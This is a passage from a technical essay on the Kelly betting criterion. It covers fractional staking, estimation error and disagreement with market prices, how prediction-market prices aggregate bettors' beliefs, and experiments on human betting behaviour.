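The Kelly stake depends only on the belief and the price, so each bet still multiplies wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The true frequency π decides how often each of these occurs. Growth per bet is therefore

π ln(p/m) + (1 − π) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

To see what this depends on, write p/m as π/m divided by π/p, and split the second ratio in the same way. The logarithms then separate into two relative entropies:

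D(π‖m) − D(π‖p)

The first term is the growth available to someone who knows the true frequency, and the second is the growth lost to the bettor's error. Growth is positive only if the belief is closer to the truth than the price is, measured by relative entropy.

In the example, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.020, so the bettor loses about 0.015 in log wealth per bet but expects to gain 0.046. The next table shows the results of smaller stakes at the same true frequency. The last column assumes the bettor starts with $1,000 and wins 45 of 100 bets.

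| Stake | Growth per bet | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Kelly stake for a belief of 0.55) | −0.015 | $225 |
| 12.5% (half of it) | 0.004 | $1,476 |
| 8.3% (Kelly stake for a belief of 0.45) | 0.005 | $1,673 |

A bettor with a belief of about 0.50 would have broken even at the full stake. That belief overestimates the probability by about five percentage points, which is also the size of the error in the price. With an overestimate of ten points, the bettor would have lost money.

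Near 0 and 1, comparing errors in percentage points can mislead. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time, YES costs $0.10, and a bettor believes the probability is 1%. The belief is off by four points and the price by five. But under the Kelly criterion, the bettor stakes 90% of their wealth on NO and loses that stake one time in twenty. Their log wealth falls by an average of about 0.025 per bet, because the belief is one-fifth of the true probability, while the price is only double it.

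### Staking a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many gamblers stake a fixed part λ of the Kelly stake, often half. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is the same as staking the full amount on a belief that lies between one's own and the price:

λ(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

The proof takes one step, since p′ − m = λ(p − m). The same holds for NO contracts. Half Kelly in the example is full Kelly with a belief of 0.475, which is closer to 0.45 than the price is, so it makes money. The best fraction is one third, which moves the belief to 0.45.

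Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret λ as the bettor's share of the evidence. Suppose the bettor's belief rests on t independent trials and the price on t′ others. Under a standard statistical model, in which a Beta distribution describes what the bettor knows about the frequency, the combined estimate is a weighted average with

λ = t/(t + t′)

A bettor who has seen 20 trials and thinks the market has seen 40 should use a λ of one third. Nobody can count trials for a single interest rate decision, so in that case t and t′ stand for a judgment about who knows more. The bettor should count only evidence that the market lacks. If the price already reflects everything the bettor knows, λ is zero.

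Averaging isn't always the right way to combine two opinions. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the example of a murder suspect. One person has found a bloody sock and puts the probability of guilt at 40%, and another has overheard a conversation and puts it at 20%. If the clues are independent and the probability was 5% before either turned up, together they imply 76%. A bettor who has the sock and knows that the price of $0.20 reflects only the conversation should bet more than the Kelly stake for a 40% belief. But a bettor can't tell from the price alone what evidence it reflects.

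Fractional Kelly also reduces risk when the belief is correct. For an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.5 + δ, Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, approximate the growth from staking a fraction a of wealth as

2aδ − a²/2

Growth is 2δ² at the Kelly stake of 2δ and 1.5δ² at half that stake. In general, betting a fraction λ of the Kelly stake produces λ(2 − λ) times the full Kelly growth. The standard deviation of log wealth is roughly proportional to the stake, so half Kelly reduces growth by a quarter and volatility by about half.

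This approximation replaces the logarithm with a parabola, which works when each bet changes wealth by a small proportion. It is good in the running example with a true frequency of 0.55, where half Kelly keeps 75% of the growth and 50% of the volatility. After 100 bets, median wealth is $31,300 with half Kelly and $96,500 with full Kelly, and the chance of losing money is about 1% with half Kelly and about 7% with full Kelly. The approximation is worse for a correct belief of 0.95 at a price of $0.90, where the Kelly stake is half the bettor's wealth. Half Kelly then keeps 70% of the growth and 42% of the volatility.

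A bettor who stakes a smaller fraction of Kelly can be more overconfident and still grow the bankroll. By the same parabola, growth is positive if the true gap, π − m, is more than λ/2 times the gap the bettor perceives, p − m. More than half of the perceived advantage has to be real at full Kelly, and more than a quarter at half Kelly. If the true frequency lies on the other side of the price from the bettor's belief, every fraction loses money, because reducing the stake doesn't change which side the bet is on.

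### When uncertainty shrinks the stake

For a bettor who maximises expected log wealth, being unsure of a probability isn't by itself a reason to bet less than full Kelly, although bettors often use it to explain fractional Kelly.

Suppose the bettor thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.75. A stake of 25% then gives growth of −0.076 or 0.167. The average is 0.046, the same as if the bettor were certain that the frequency was 0.55. At any stake, expected log wealth is a linear function of the probability, so averaging over possible probabilities gives the same result as using their mean, and the best stake is still 25%.

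The uncertainty matters after the bet is settled if the next event has the same unknown frequency. A single win should raise this bettor's belief from 0.55 to 0.62, while someone certain that the frequency is 0.55 would stay at 0.55.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, seem to conclude the opposite. They show that a bettor who doesn't know the probability exactly should reduce the stake, and report that doing so improved on the raw Kelly criterion in a simulation and in tennis betting data. In their model, as Morse describes it in *Fractional Kelly*, the true probability is fixed and the bettor's estimate varies randomly around it. The bettor multiplies the Kelly stake for that estimate by a factor k, chosen to maximise growth averaged over all the estimates the bettor might have made.

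If the estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of σ, the parabola gives

k = (π − m)²/((π − m)² + σ²)

*Never Go Full Kelly* recommends this formula as a rule of thumb. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average stake, but they still raise the average cost of betting because that cost grows with the square of the stake. For a true probability of 0.70 at even money, the formula gives 0.50 of the Kelly stake when σ is 0.20 and 0.94 when σ is 0.05. Morse's numerical calculations also give about half the Kelly stake in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

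The comments under the post include a long debate about whether this is a reason to bet less. One commenter objects that the calculation is done from the viewpoint of someone who knows the true probability, whereas a bettor has only an estimate and should do what is best given that estimate. Morse also has doubts about the method, finding it neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, shows how the two views fit together. Suppose true advantages vary from bet to bet around zero with variance s², and the bettor's raw estimates add errors with variance τ². The best fraction of the raw stake is

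s²/(s² + τ²)

A Bayesian would also multiply the estimated gap by this factor before betting. If true gaps between frequency and price are typically five percentage points and the bettor's errors are typically seven, the factor is about one third. A raw gap of 15 points becomes a gap of about five, and the bettor should stake the full Kelly amount for that smaller gap. Shrinking both the belief and the stake would correct the same error twice. If the errors have a larger variance than the true gaps, staking the full Kelly amount on raw estimates has negative expected growth.

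The stake therefore needs shrinking when the probability in the formula isn't the mean of what the bettor believes after considering all the evidence. A raw frequency is a common example. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) describes a bet that usually gains $1 per dollar staked but occasionally loses $100. It objects that the Kelly criterion never stakes more than 1% of the account on this bet, even if a loss is extremely unlikely. But at a 1% stake, one loss would wipe out the account. The bet is equivalent to a YES contract at $0.99, and if the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000, the Kelly bettor risks 90% of their wealth.

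Hsieh and colleagues prefer a bettor who relies on past results. A bettor who has seen 50 results has a 95% chance of having seen no losses, and would then conclude that the bet always wins. If the bettor had initially considered all win frequencies equally likely, the mean estimate after 50 straight wins would be 51/52, or about 0.981. That is less than the price, so the bettor should not buy the contract.

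Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, compares raw estimates with means in simulated races. The raw estimates come from a statistical model with its coefficients set to their most likely values, while the means average the model's probabilities over the range of plausible coefficients. Over four experiments of 2,500 races each, total expected growth was 27.5 with the true probabilities, 18.1 with the raw estimates and 18.5 with the means. Betting half Kelly on the raw estimates reduced it to 13.3.

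Estimation error reduced growth by a third in this simulation, and neither correction recovered much of the loss. But two of the simulation's assumptions favor full Kelly. Metel drew the true coefficients from the same distribution the bettor used, so the bettor was never more wrong than expected. Every horse in a race also had the same odds, so the odds contained no information that the bettor had missed.

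The rule of thumb also assumes that the bettor can take either side. Aldous and Bruss consider a bettor who can take only one side, at even money, and skips the bet when their estimate is below 0.5. If the true advantage and the standard deviation of the error in the estimate are both five percentage points, this bettor's average growth is 0.0012, compared with 0.0050 for someone who knows the true probability. If the bettor could take either side, full Kelly would average zero growth, because some errors would lead to bets on the wrong side. In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve the one-sided bettor's growth by allowing for error.

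A bettor can keep records to check whether their forecasts are calibrated, which means, for example, that events given a probability of 55% happen 55% of the time. Aldous and Bruss distinguish calibrated estimates from unbiased ones, which average out to the true probability across events that share it. Baker and McHale's estimates are unbiased but not calibrated, because the highest ones tend to be too high.

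A bettor whose forecasts are calibrated can still lose money when market prices are more accurate. Suppose someone gives every team in a league a 50% chance of winning each match. If half the teams win, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if the prices are also accurate, teams priced at $0.40 win 40% of the time, and betting the Kelly fraction on a belief of 0.50 loses 0.020 in log wealth per bet on average. A bettor needs probabilities that are calibrated among events with the same price.

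### Making money with a worse forecast than the market's

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still profit. Hubáček and Šír (2020) prove in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that this is possible if the forecaster's errors have little correlation with the errors in the prices. They recommend training forecasting models to be different from the market as well as accurate. They also point out that a market maker has to quote a price for everything, while a trader can pick which quotes to accept.

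This seems to contradict the rule that growth is positive only if the belief is closer to the truth than the price. But a weighted average of belief and price can be more accurate than either. Suppose the price typically misses the true frequency by five percentage points and the belief by ten, and the errors are independent. *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the best weight on the belief as

λ = (variance of the price's error)/(sum of the two variances)

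which is 25/125, or 0.2. The average then misses by about 4.5 points. At prices near $0.40, one fifth of the Kelly stake gives growth of about 0.001 per bet, while the full stake loses about 0.016. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero, and the belief is useless for betting.

The gain is small, and Hubáček and Šír mostly leave the spread out of their calculations. In this example the combined belief typically differs from the price by only about two points, so a spread of a cent or two would eliminate much of the profit.

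Bill Benter used this kind of combination to bet on horses in Hong Kong. According to *KellyBench*, he merged his model's probabilities with those implied by the public odds before looking for bets. He then staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount, to allow for the error that remained.

Past bets can show how much weight the belief deserves. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives a formula for how far to trust a model that departs from historical frequencies. With prices in place of those frequencies, it becomes

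λ = sum of (p − m)(x − m)/sum of (p − m)²

where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This choice minimises the squared error of the combined forecasts. In the running example p − m is always 0.15 and x − m averages 0.05, so λ comes out at one third. Unfortunately, after 100 bets the estimate has a standard error that is also about one third, so the bettor could easily conclude that λ is zero or two thirds.

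Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest adjusting λ after every result. One way is to split $1,000 into two accounts of $500, keep one in cash, and bet from the other at full Kelly. λ starts at 0.5, which is half Kelly. After a win the betting account holds $687.50 of a total of $1,187.50, so λ rises to 0.58, and after a loss it falls to 0.43.

The bettor always ends with at least half of what they would have had by never betting, and at least half of what full Kelly would have produced. If the true frequency is 0.45 and they win 45 of 100 bets, they end with $612, compared with $225 under full Kelly. If the true frequency is 0.55 and they win 55, they end with about $48,700, compared with $96,500 under full Kelly.

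### Disagreement as evidence

To buy a YES contract at $0.40, the bettor needs someone willing to sell it. That person may know something.

Economists have formalized this idea in no-trade theorems, which Beygelzimer and colleagues trace to Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 work. Suppose all traders start from the same prior probabilities, trade only for profit, and know that everyone else is rational. A seller at $0.40 must have reason to think the event's probability is below 40%, so a buyer who meets a willing seller should lower their own estimate, and a seller who meets a willing buyer should raise theirs. Once neither can learn anything more from the other's willingness to trade, they can't both expect to profit, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The price then reflects at least as much information as any one trader has, and the right λ is zero.

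A less extreme version of the argument applies to ordinary markets. Suppose that some sellers already know whether the interest rate cut is coming and sell YES only if it isn't, while the rest sell for reasons unrelated to the cut. If a tenth of the sellers are informed, an offer to sell should lower the bettor's belief from 0.55 to 0.52. If half are informed, it should fall to 0.38, which makes the contract worth less than $0.40. The bettor can buy contracts most easily when they are worth least, a problem economists call adverse selection.

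The bettor's own choices add another kind of selection. Metel points out that errors don't cancel out over many bets, because the outcomes a bettor overestimates look the most attractive and get the largest stakes. Suppose 100 contracts are priced exactly right, and a bettor's estimates typically miss by five percentage points. About five contracts will seem mispriced by more than ten points. The bettor will stake the most on these, even though their apparent advantage is entirely due to error.

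Aldous and Bruss consider two friends who disagree about a probability and bet at the midpoint between their estimates, with stakes proportional to the disagreement. If both estimates are unbiased, each friend's expected profit is proportional to the variance of the other's error minus the variance of their own. The more accurate friend makes money on average, although both thought the bet was favourable.

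People still trade, as Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem's assumptions suggest why. Traders don't all start from the same prior. Two economists with identical data may disagree about how central banks behave, and neither has to treat the other's view as new information. Traders also have different information, and they need some reward for finding it. Hubáček and Šír note that if prices were always right, nobody would look for mistakes, and errors would soon appear.

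Traders also differ in their motives. A property developer who would lose money if rates stayed high might buy NO contracts as insurance, even at a price they think is slightly too high. A bettor who takes the other side by buying YES is trading with someone who has no special information about the rate cut.

These replies explain why λ can be above zero, but they don't show that any particular bettor's λ should be. Beygelzimer and colleagues still think it is often prudent to put substantial weight on the price. They mention an online prediction contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

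### Bet or update

Users of the forum LessWrong have debated the same problem as a question of honesty. One proposed norm, "bet or update", is that people who disagree should either bet or change their minds. *Kelly Bet or Update?* proposes a stricter version, in which they should bet the full Kelly stake or update. The post argues that a token bet of a few dollars hardly differs from no bet, and that someone who stakes less than the Kelly amount should either admit that their real probability is closer to the price or explain why the logarithm doesn't describe how they value money.

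The post at first denied that doubt about one's own model could justify fractional Kelly. Its example was a bettor who is 90% sure of a model and, to be safe, multiplies all its probabilities by 0.9. A belief of 0.55 becomes 0.495, so at a price of $0.50 the bettor stops betting, whereas fractional Kelly would only reduce the stake. A commenter replied that the event can still happen if the model is wrong, and that the sensible fallback is the market's probability. The belief then becomes 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.545, which leads to exactly 90% of the Kelly stake. The post accepts this but points out that someone who bets a quarter of the Kelly stake for this reason is giving their own view only 25% of the weight.

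Some commenters thought that such a low weight could be reasonable, because most everyday bets come from someone who has thought about the question and chosen to offer the bet. Others gave reasons unrelated to belief, such as the harm of losing one's savings or the risk that several open bets might all fail together. The post's compromise is a separate fund of perhaps $100 for betting at full Kelly, though one reader objected that this just brings back small stakes.

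How much an offer should change someone's mind depends on its size and on who makes it. *Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019) compares a stranger who offers 2 to 1 on an election for $10 with one who offers the same odds for $10,000. The second stranger probably knows more. But anyone who adopts a stranger's odds because of a five-cent bet is easy to fool. A commenter adds that bookmakers, who face this problem every day, limit well-informed customers to small bets and use those bets to correct their odds.

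Refusing a bet doesn't always mean the bettor should lower their probability that it would win. A commenter on *Kelly Bet or Update?* imagines a pot of gold behind one of a million doors. The host picks the right door and two others, chooses one of the three at random, and offers an even-money bet that the gold is behind it. The offer raises that door's probability from one in a million to one in three, which is still too low for an even-money bet, so the player should refuse. If the player could also bet against the door at even money, they should. On an exchange that sells both YES and NO, only a belief inside the no-bet band, or a goal other than expected log wealth, justifies staying out.

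## What the price means when every bettor follows the rule

If everyone in the market is a Kelly bettor, the price of a contract is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. The interest rate contract in the running example costs $0.40, so that average would be a 40% probability. A bettor who disagrees with the price disagrees with this average.

### The price that balances the trades

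Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so bettors have to want equal numbers of each. Beygelzimer and colleagues work out the price at which they do. They assume that bettors take the price as given, which means that nobody expects their own trades to move it. By the earlier formula, a Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief p wants

w(p − m)/(m(1 − m))

YES contracts, counting NO contracts as negative. At the right price these numbers add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

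m = (sum of w × p)/(sum of w)

Suppose the market consists of two people with $1,000 each, whose beliefs are 0.55 and 0.25. The price is the average of their beliefs, 0.40. At that price, the first bettor wants 625 yes contracts, which cost $250, and the second wants 625 no contracts, which cost $375. The exchange collects $625 in total, which is exactly what it will owe the winner. If the second bettor had $3,000, the average weighted by wealth would put the price at (550 + 750)/4,000, or 0.325.

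The average includes the bettor's own belief, so that belief is closer to the price than to the average belief of everyone else. In the market where two bettors have $1,000 each, the first bettor's belief is 15 percentage points from the price but 30 points from the other bettor's. For a bettor with 1% of the money, the two gaps are almost the same.

The price equals the plain average of beliefs only if wealth and belief are uncorrelated. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) shows that the price minus the plain average equals the covariance of wealth and belief divided by average wealth. When the sceptic has $3,000, this is 0.325 − 0.40 = −0.075. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that the price, which weights beliefs by wealth, may be a better forecast than the plain average if people with a record of good judgment have become richer.

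A bettor who stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount also has less influence on the price, equal to that of a full Kelly bettor with λ times the wealth. If the bettor with a belief of 0.55 switches to half Kelly, their $1,000 counts as $500 and the price falls from 0.40 to 0.35.

### Settlement as Bayes' rule

As before, each Kelly bettor's wealth changes by the factor p/m if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Let s be a bettor's share of all the money in the market. If the event happens, the new share is

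s × p/m

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The old share corresponds to the prior probability that the bettor is right, p is the probability of the evidence if the bettor is right, and m is the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose a person thinks such events happen either 55% or 25% of the time, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. This person's probability for the first event is 0.40. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 55% hypothesis to 0.5 × 0.55/0.40, or 0.6875. In the market, the bettor with a belief of 0.55 now has $1,375 of the $2,000, which is also 68.75%. The price of the next such contract rises to 0.456, the same as the person's new probability. If the first event doesn't happen, the next price is 0.363. The price changes even though neither bettor has changed their mind, because the one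 who was closer to the outcome now has more money and so more influence on the price.

Money can also change hands before an event settles. In an example from Beuoy, Bob and Alice each have $50 to bet on a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance and Alice gives it 50%, so the price is $0.65 and Bob spends $21.43 on contracts. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his estimate to 50%. The price falls to $0.50, and Bob's cash and contracts are now worth $45. Later, Alice raises her estimate to 80% one quarter before Bob does, and gains again. Their bets cancel out each time they agree, so Bob loses $9.45 whoever wins the game. He loses because Alice twice reached the shared estimate first.

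### A limit on how badly the price can do

The log loss of a forecast is its logarithmic score with the sign reversed. Add this up over many events for the price, and do the same for each bettor's beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that for every bettor,

log loss of the price ≤ log loss of the bettor + ln(1/s)

where s is the bettor's share of the money at the start. The proof takes one line. After any number of events, the bettor's share has become s × e^(log loss of the price − log loss of the bettor), and no share can exceed 1.

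With 100 equally rich bettors, the price's total log loss can exceed the best bettor's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. That is about 0.03 per event over 150 events and 0.0005 per event over 10,000. The bound holds however the outcomes arise, even if an adversary chooses them. But it compares the price only with the bettors in the market, so if they are all badly wrong, the price is too.

The same limit applies to a bettor's winnings. The earlier example of a Kelly bettor who turned $1,000 into $96,500 over 100 bets assumed a constant price of $0.40. If that $1,000 had been 1% of all the money in the market, the bettor would now own nearly all of it, and the price would have moved close to $0.55 as the bettor's share grew. The price can stay at $0.40 only if the bettor is small compared with the market or other people keep bringing in new money.

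### Simulated markets

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market with 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and had fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The bettors traded on 150 events in a row, each with a true probability of 0.5. When all of them bet full Kelly, the price stayed very close to the share of events that had happened so far. After 15 events, of which 10 had happened, bettors with beliefs near two thirds were the richest. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the Beta distribution for an unknown frequency given those results.

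In a second simulation the bettors used λ = 0.2, and the price kept fluctuating long after the observed frequency had settled near 0.5. The price closely matched a discounted frequency, in which each event counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so an event 17 rounds ago counts half as much as the latest. Beygelzimer and colleagues chose 0.96 by hand to fit the simulated prices, so the close match describes this market without testing a prediction.

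A little algebra explains the difference. If everyone uses the same λ, each settlement changes the price by

λV(x − m)/(m(1 − m))

where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and V is the variance of beliefs, weighted by wealth. Under full Kelly, the money soon collects around the beliefs that fit the results. V shrinks, and each new event moves the price less, just as one more observation matters less to a long-run average. With λ = 0.2 the money stays spread over many beliefs, so V remains large. A discount factor of 0.96 means that the price moves 4% of the way towards each new outcome, however many events have gone before.

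With 100 beliefs between 0 and 1, some bettor's belief is always close to the true frequency. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) studies a market with only two beliefs, 0.3 and 0.8, and a true frequency of 0.6. Under full Kelly, the bettor who believes 0.8 ends up with all the money, because 0.8 is closer to 0.6 in relative entropy, and the price goes to 0.8. When both bettors stake only 1% of the Kelly amount, both keep some money and the average price is very close to 0.6.

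*Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) found that cautious betting improves a market's forecasts less than it first appeared to. If two bettors each stake a fraction λ of the Kelly bet and both survive, the price keeps moving between their beliefs. Its average approaches the true frequency only as λ goes to zero. At the commonly used values of 0.25 and 0.5, the average is clearly biased towards the more accurate bettor's belief. It is still closer to the truth than either belief when measured by relative entropy, though not always when measured in percentage points.

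Bottazzi and Giachini also tried a bettor who adopts the previous price as their belief. This was profitable in every case they calculated, as long as the bettor was too small to affect the price. But if one of only two bettors does it, the price drifts to the other's belief, even if the imitator began by believing the true frequency. Imitation by large bettors can therefore make the price less accurate.

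### A mistaken counterexample

Meister argues that the price can differ greatly from the wealth-weighted mean belief even if every bettor maximises expected log wealth. This contradicts the formula for the price, so either Meister's claim or the formula must be wrong.

His first example has two investors. One is certain that the event won't happen and stakes their only dollar on NO, while the other thinks it will probably happen. If the price is $0.40 and the second investor's belief is 0.60, they stake a third of their wealth on YES. Meister's equation requires the two stakes to be equal in dollars, so the second investor must have $3. The mean belief, weighted by wealth, is then (3 × 0.60 + 1 × 0)/4, or 0.45, which differs from the price.

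Equal stakes don't balance this market. A dollar buys 2.5 YES contracts at $0.40 but only 1.67 NO contracts at $0.60. With a dollar staked on each side, the exchange would hold $2 and owe $2.50 if the event happened. For the numbers of contracts to match, the second investor must have $2 and stake 67 cents, which buys 1.67 YES contracts. The mean belief, weighted by wealth, is then (2 × 0.60 + 1 × 0)/3 = 0.40, which equals the price.

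In Meister's second example, one investor is certain that the event will happen. His equation does balance contracts in this case, because it counts the other side's position as a sale of YES at the same price, and he finds that the mean belief equals the price. He also describes a market in which everyone is certain either that the event will happen or that it won't, and says that the smallest imbalance would drive the price to zero or one. However, if the believers have $51 and the doubters have $49, a price of $0.51, which matches the mean belief, lets each side spend all its money on 100 contracts.

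### When price and mean belief do differ

Meister's broader warning that a price need not be a probability is correct for other reasons, one of which is that people may not be Kelly bettors. For the same two people with $1,000 each and beliefs of 0.55 and 0.25, the table shows the price that balances their trades if both have the same utility function.

| Utility of wealth w | Price |
|---|---|
| −1/w | 0.395 |
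| ln w | 0.40 |
| √w | 0.41 |
| w | 0.50 |

The last row is the case that Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed for a large population. His traders maximise expected wealth but have limited budgets, so each spends the whole budget on whichever contract looks cheap. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief is above it. At a price of $0.40, 40% of them have beliefs above 0.40 and 60% have beliefs below it, but the price doesn't depend on how far above or below. The mean belief can be anywhere between

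m² and 2m − m²

At $0.40 this range is 0.16 to 0.64. The mean is near the bottom if the 60% think the event is impossible and the 40% have beliefs just above the price. It is near the top if the 60% have beliefs just below the price and the 40% are certain the event will happen. The range is widest at $0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this a worst case. They calculated prices for several other utility functions and found that if beliefs are spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the mean belief. The gap grows as beliefs spread more widely. Traders who are less cautious than Kelly bettors push the price towards $0.50, and more cautious traders push it towards $0 or $1, as in the table. He and Treich prove that, among people with equal wealth and the same utility function, only logarithmic utility makes the price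 equal the mean for every set of beliefs.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz used real market data to estimate the gap between price and mean belief. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost $0.55, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was the more likely winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the mean beliefs that would fit both figures under seven assumptions about utility and three about the distribution of beliefs. The results ranged from 0.542 to 0.586, and Manski's model gave the highest.

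They also had 1.4 million probability estimates from an American football forecasting contest. Market prices for the same games were slightly further from $0.50 than the average estimate. A relative risk aversion of 5 fitted best, compared with 1 for Kelly bettors and 2 for people with utility −1/w. The contestants weren't necessarily the people trading, so this is only weak evidence about how cautious traders are.

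Even when every bettor follows the Kelly rule, the price can differ from the mean belief if the event affects their wealth in other ways. Suppose everyone has $1,000 and would save $200 on their mortgage if the interest rate cut came. They favour NO contracts as insurance against missing out on that saving. With a mean belief of 0.40, the formula from He and Treich then gives a price of about $0.357.

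Fees keep a bettor whose belief falls inside the no-bet band from trading, so that belief has no influence on the price. A bookmaker also has a reason to set a price away from the mean. Zhu and colleagues show that a bookmaker who charges no margin and faces Kelly bettors expects a profit only if the price lies between the bookmaker's own belief and the customers' average belief. The expected profit is zero if the price equals that average.

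### Bettors who move the price

All these prices depend on bettors ignoring their own effect on the market. That is reasonable for a bettor with 1% of the money, but not for one with half of it.

Suppose the bettor with a belief of 0.55 realises that the other person, a Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.25, will sell fewer contracts at lower prices. The other person will sell 625 contracts at $0.40, or about 415 at about $0.344. Buying the smaller amount maximises the bettor's expected log wealth. It raises expected growth from 0.046 to 0.063 because the lower price more than makes up for having fewer contracts. The price is now well below the mean belief of 0.40 because the bettor buys less than the Kelly rule prescribes at that price, while the other person still follows the rule.

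The price may still settle when traders aren't price takers. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) studies people who take turns trading with an automated market maker, which changes its price after each trade. The price converges to a limit at which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) examined 41.6 million prediction market trades and found that informed trading moves prices more in single-name markets (in finance, contracts tied to one entity, such as a company) than in broad-based ones. A large bettor who calculates the Kelly stake from the first quoted price is therefore more likely to buy too much in a single-name market.

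## Tests with people, betting records and language models

A bettor can lose money because their belief is worse than the price or because their stake is wrong for their belief. Most betting records don't separate these causes. In a laboratory game, experimenters can tell players the true probability, which makes staking mistakes easy to see, but the players never have to judge a market. Researchers can replay past odds to test several staking rules on the same forecasts, but they have to assume that somebody would have accepted every bet. Language models that trade on their own have to both estimate a probability and choose a stake, so it's harder to tell why they lose.

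### A coin with known odds

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes. The players, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, knew that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could bet any part of their money on heads or tails at even odds and kept their final balance, up to a cap of $250. They learned the size of the cap only if they placed a bet that could take them to it.

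The Kelly stake is 20%, as it was for Kelly's noisy wire. A Kelly bettor first bets $5 on heads, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss.

About 28% of the players went bust, which Haghani and Dewey define as finishing with less than $2, and a third finished with less than they started with. Only 21% reached the cap, and the average payout was $91. In simulations, players who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time and received an average payout of just under $240.

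That comparison is somewhat unfair to the real players. The simulated players had time for about 300 flips, but the real players averaged 119, partly because going bust or reaching the cap ended the game. Over 119 flips, someone staking 20% reaches the cap only about two thirds of the time, which is still about three times the real players' rate.

The average stake was 15% of the player's wealth. Someone who stakes 15% every time gets 94% of a Kelly bettor's growth rate. But the players' stakes varied a lot, which lowers growth because the growth rate is a concave function of the stake. A player who stakes 5% on four flips and 55% on the fifth also averages 15%, but their expected log wealth falls by about 0.004 per flip. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip. Others raised their bets after losing, or made small bets of a fixed size to avoid going bust.

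Some of the losses came from mistaken beliefs, even though the players knew the odds. Two thirds of them bet on tails at least once, and nearly half did so more than five times, although a dollar bet on tails loses 20 cents on average. A player might bet on tails once or twice out of curiosity. But the 13 players who chose tails most often were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, which suggests that they thought tails was due.

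The cap makes the game an imperfect test of the Kelly criterion. In the simulations, a 5% stake and a 40% stake both reached the cap about 70% of the time, although wealth grows with a 5% stake and slowly shrinks with a 40% stake. The 40% stake produces such large swings that most players reach $250 at some point, and the game stops before they can lose it. The $25 was also a small part of most players' wealth, which gave them a reason to take more risk with it. But a player who went bust lost the chance to bet on the remaining flips.

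Only five of the players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and knowing about it didn't obviously help two of them. One barely doubled the $25, and the other had only broken even after about 100 flips. Haghani and Dewey discussed betting strategies with the players afterwards and thought they would do better a second time, but didn't test this. The experiment shows that people with some financial training can stake badly on a bet they understand, but it didn't measure how much the formula would help them.

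### Does risk-taking follow the growth rate?

Peters's argument about time averages predicts that people who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible will maximise expected wealth when gains add up and expected log wealth when gains compound. Standard economic models instead assume that each person has a fixed attitude to risk.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this with 18 people over two days. Each person started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and learned what a set of images did to their money. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied their money by a fixed factor. The participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each an even chance between two images. They didn't see the results, but at the end of the day the experimenters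 applied ten of them, chosen at random, to each person's money.

In 25 of the choices each day, someone maximising expected wealth and someone maximising expected log wealth would choose different gambles. Participants chose the gamble with the higher expected log wealth 49% of the time on the adding day and 72% on the multiplying day. Meder and colleagues then used all the choices to estimate risk aversion, on a scale where 0 means maximising expected wealth and 1 means maximising expected log wealth. The most likely values were 0.15 on the adding day and 1.15 on the multiplying day, close to the predicted 0 and 1.

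The evidence that people changed their choices between days is stronger than the evidence that they maximised expected wealth on the adding day. They chose the logarithmic option 49% of the time that day, much more often than they would have if they had been maximising expected wealth.

Choices on the multiplying day alone can't distinguish the theories. As Collins points out in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, a person with logarithmic utility and a person maximising growth make the same calculation when gains compound. The change between days is harder to explain with a fixed utility function, but people could produce it without thinking about growth. For example, a participant might rank the images from worst to best and pick the pair with the higher average rank. If the images are evenly spaced in kroner on one day and in percentage changes on the other, this participant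 will appear to switch from maximising expected wealth to maximising expected log wealth.

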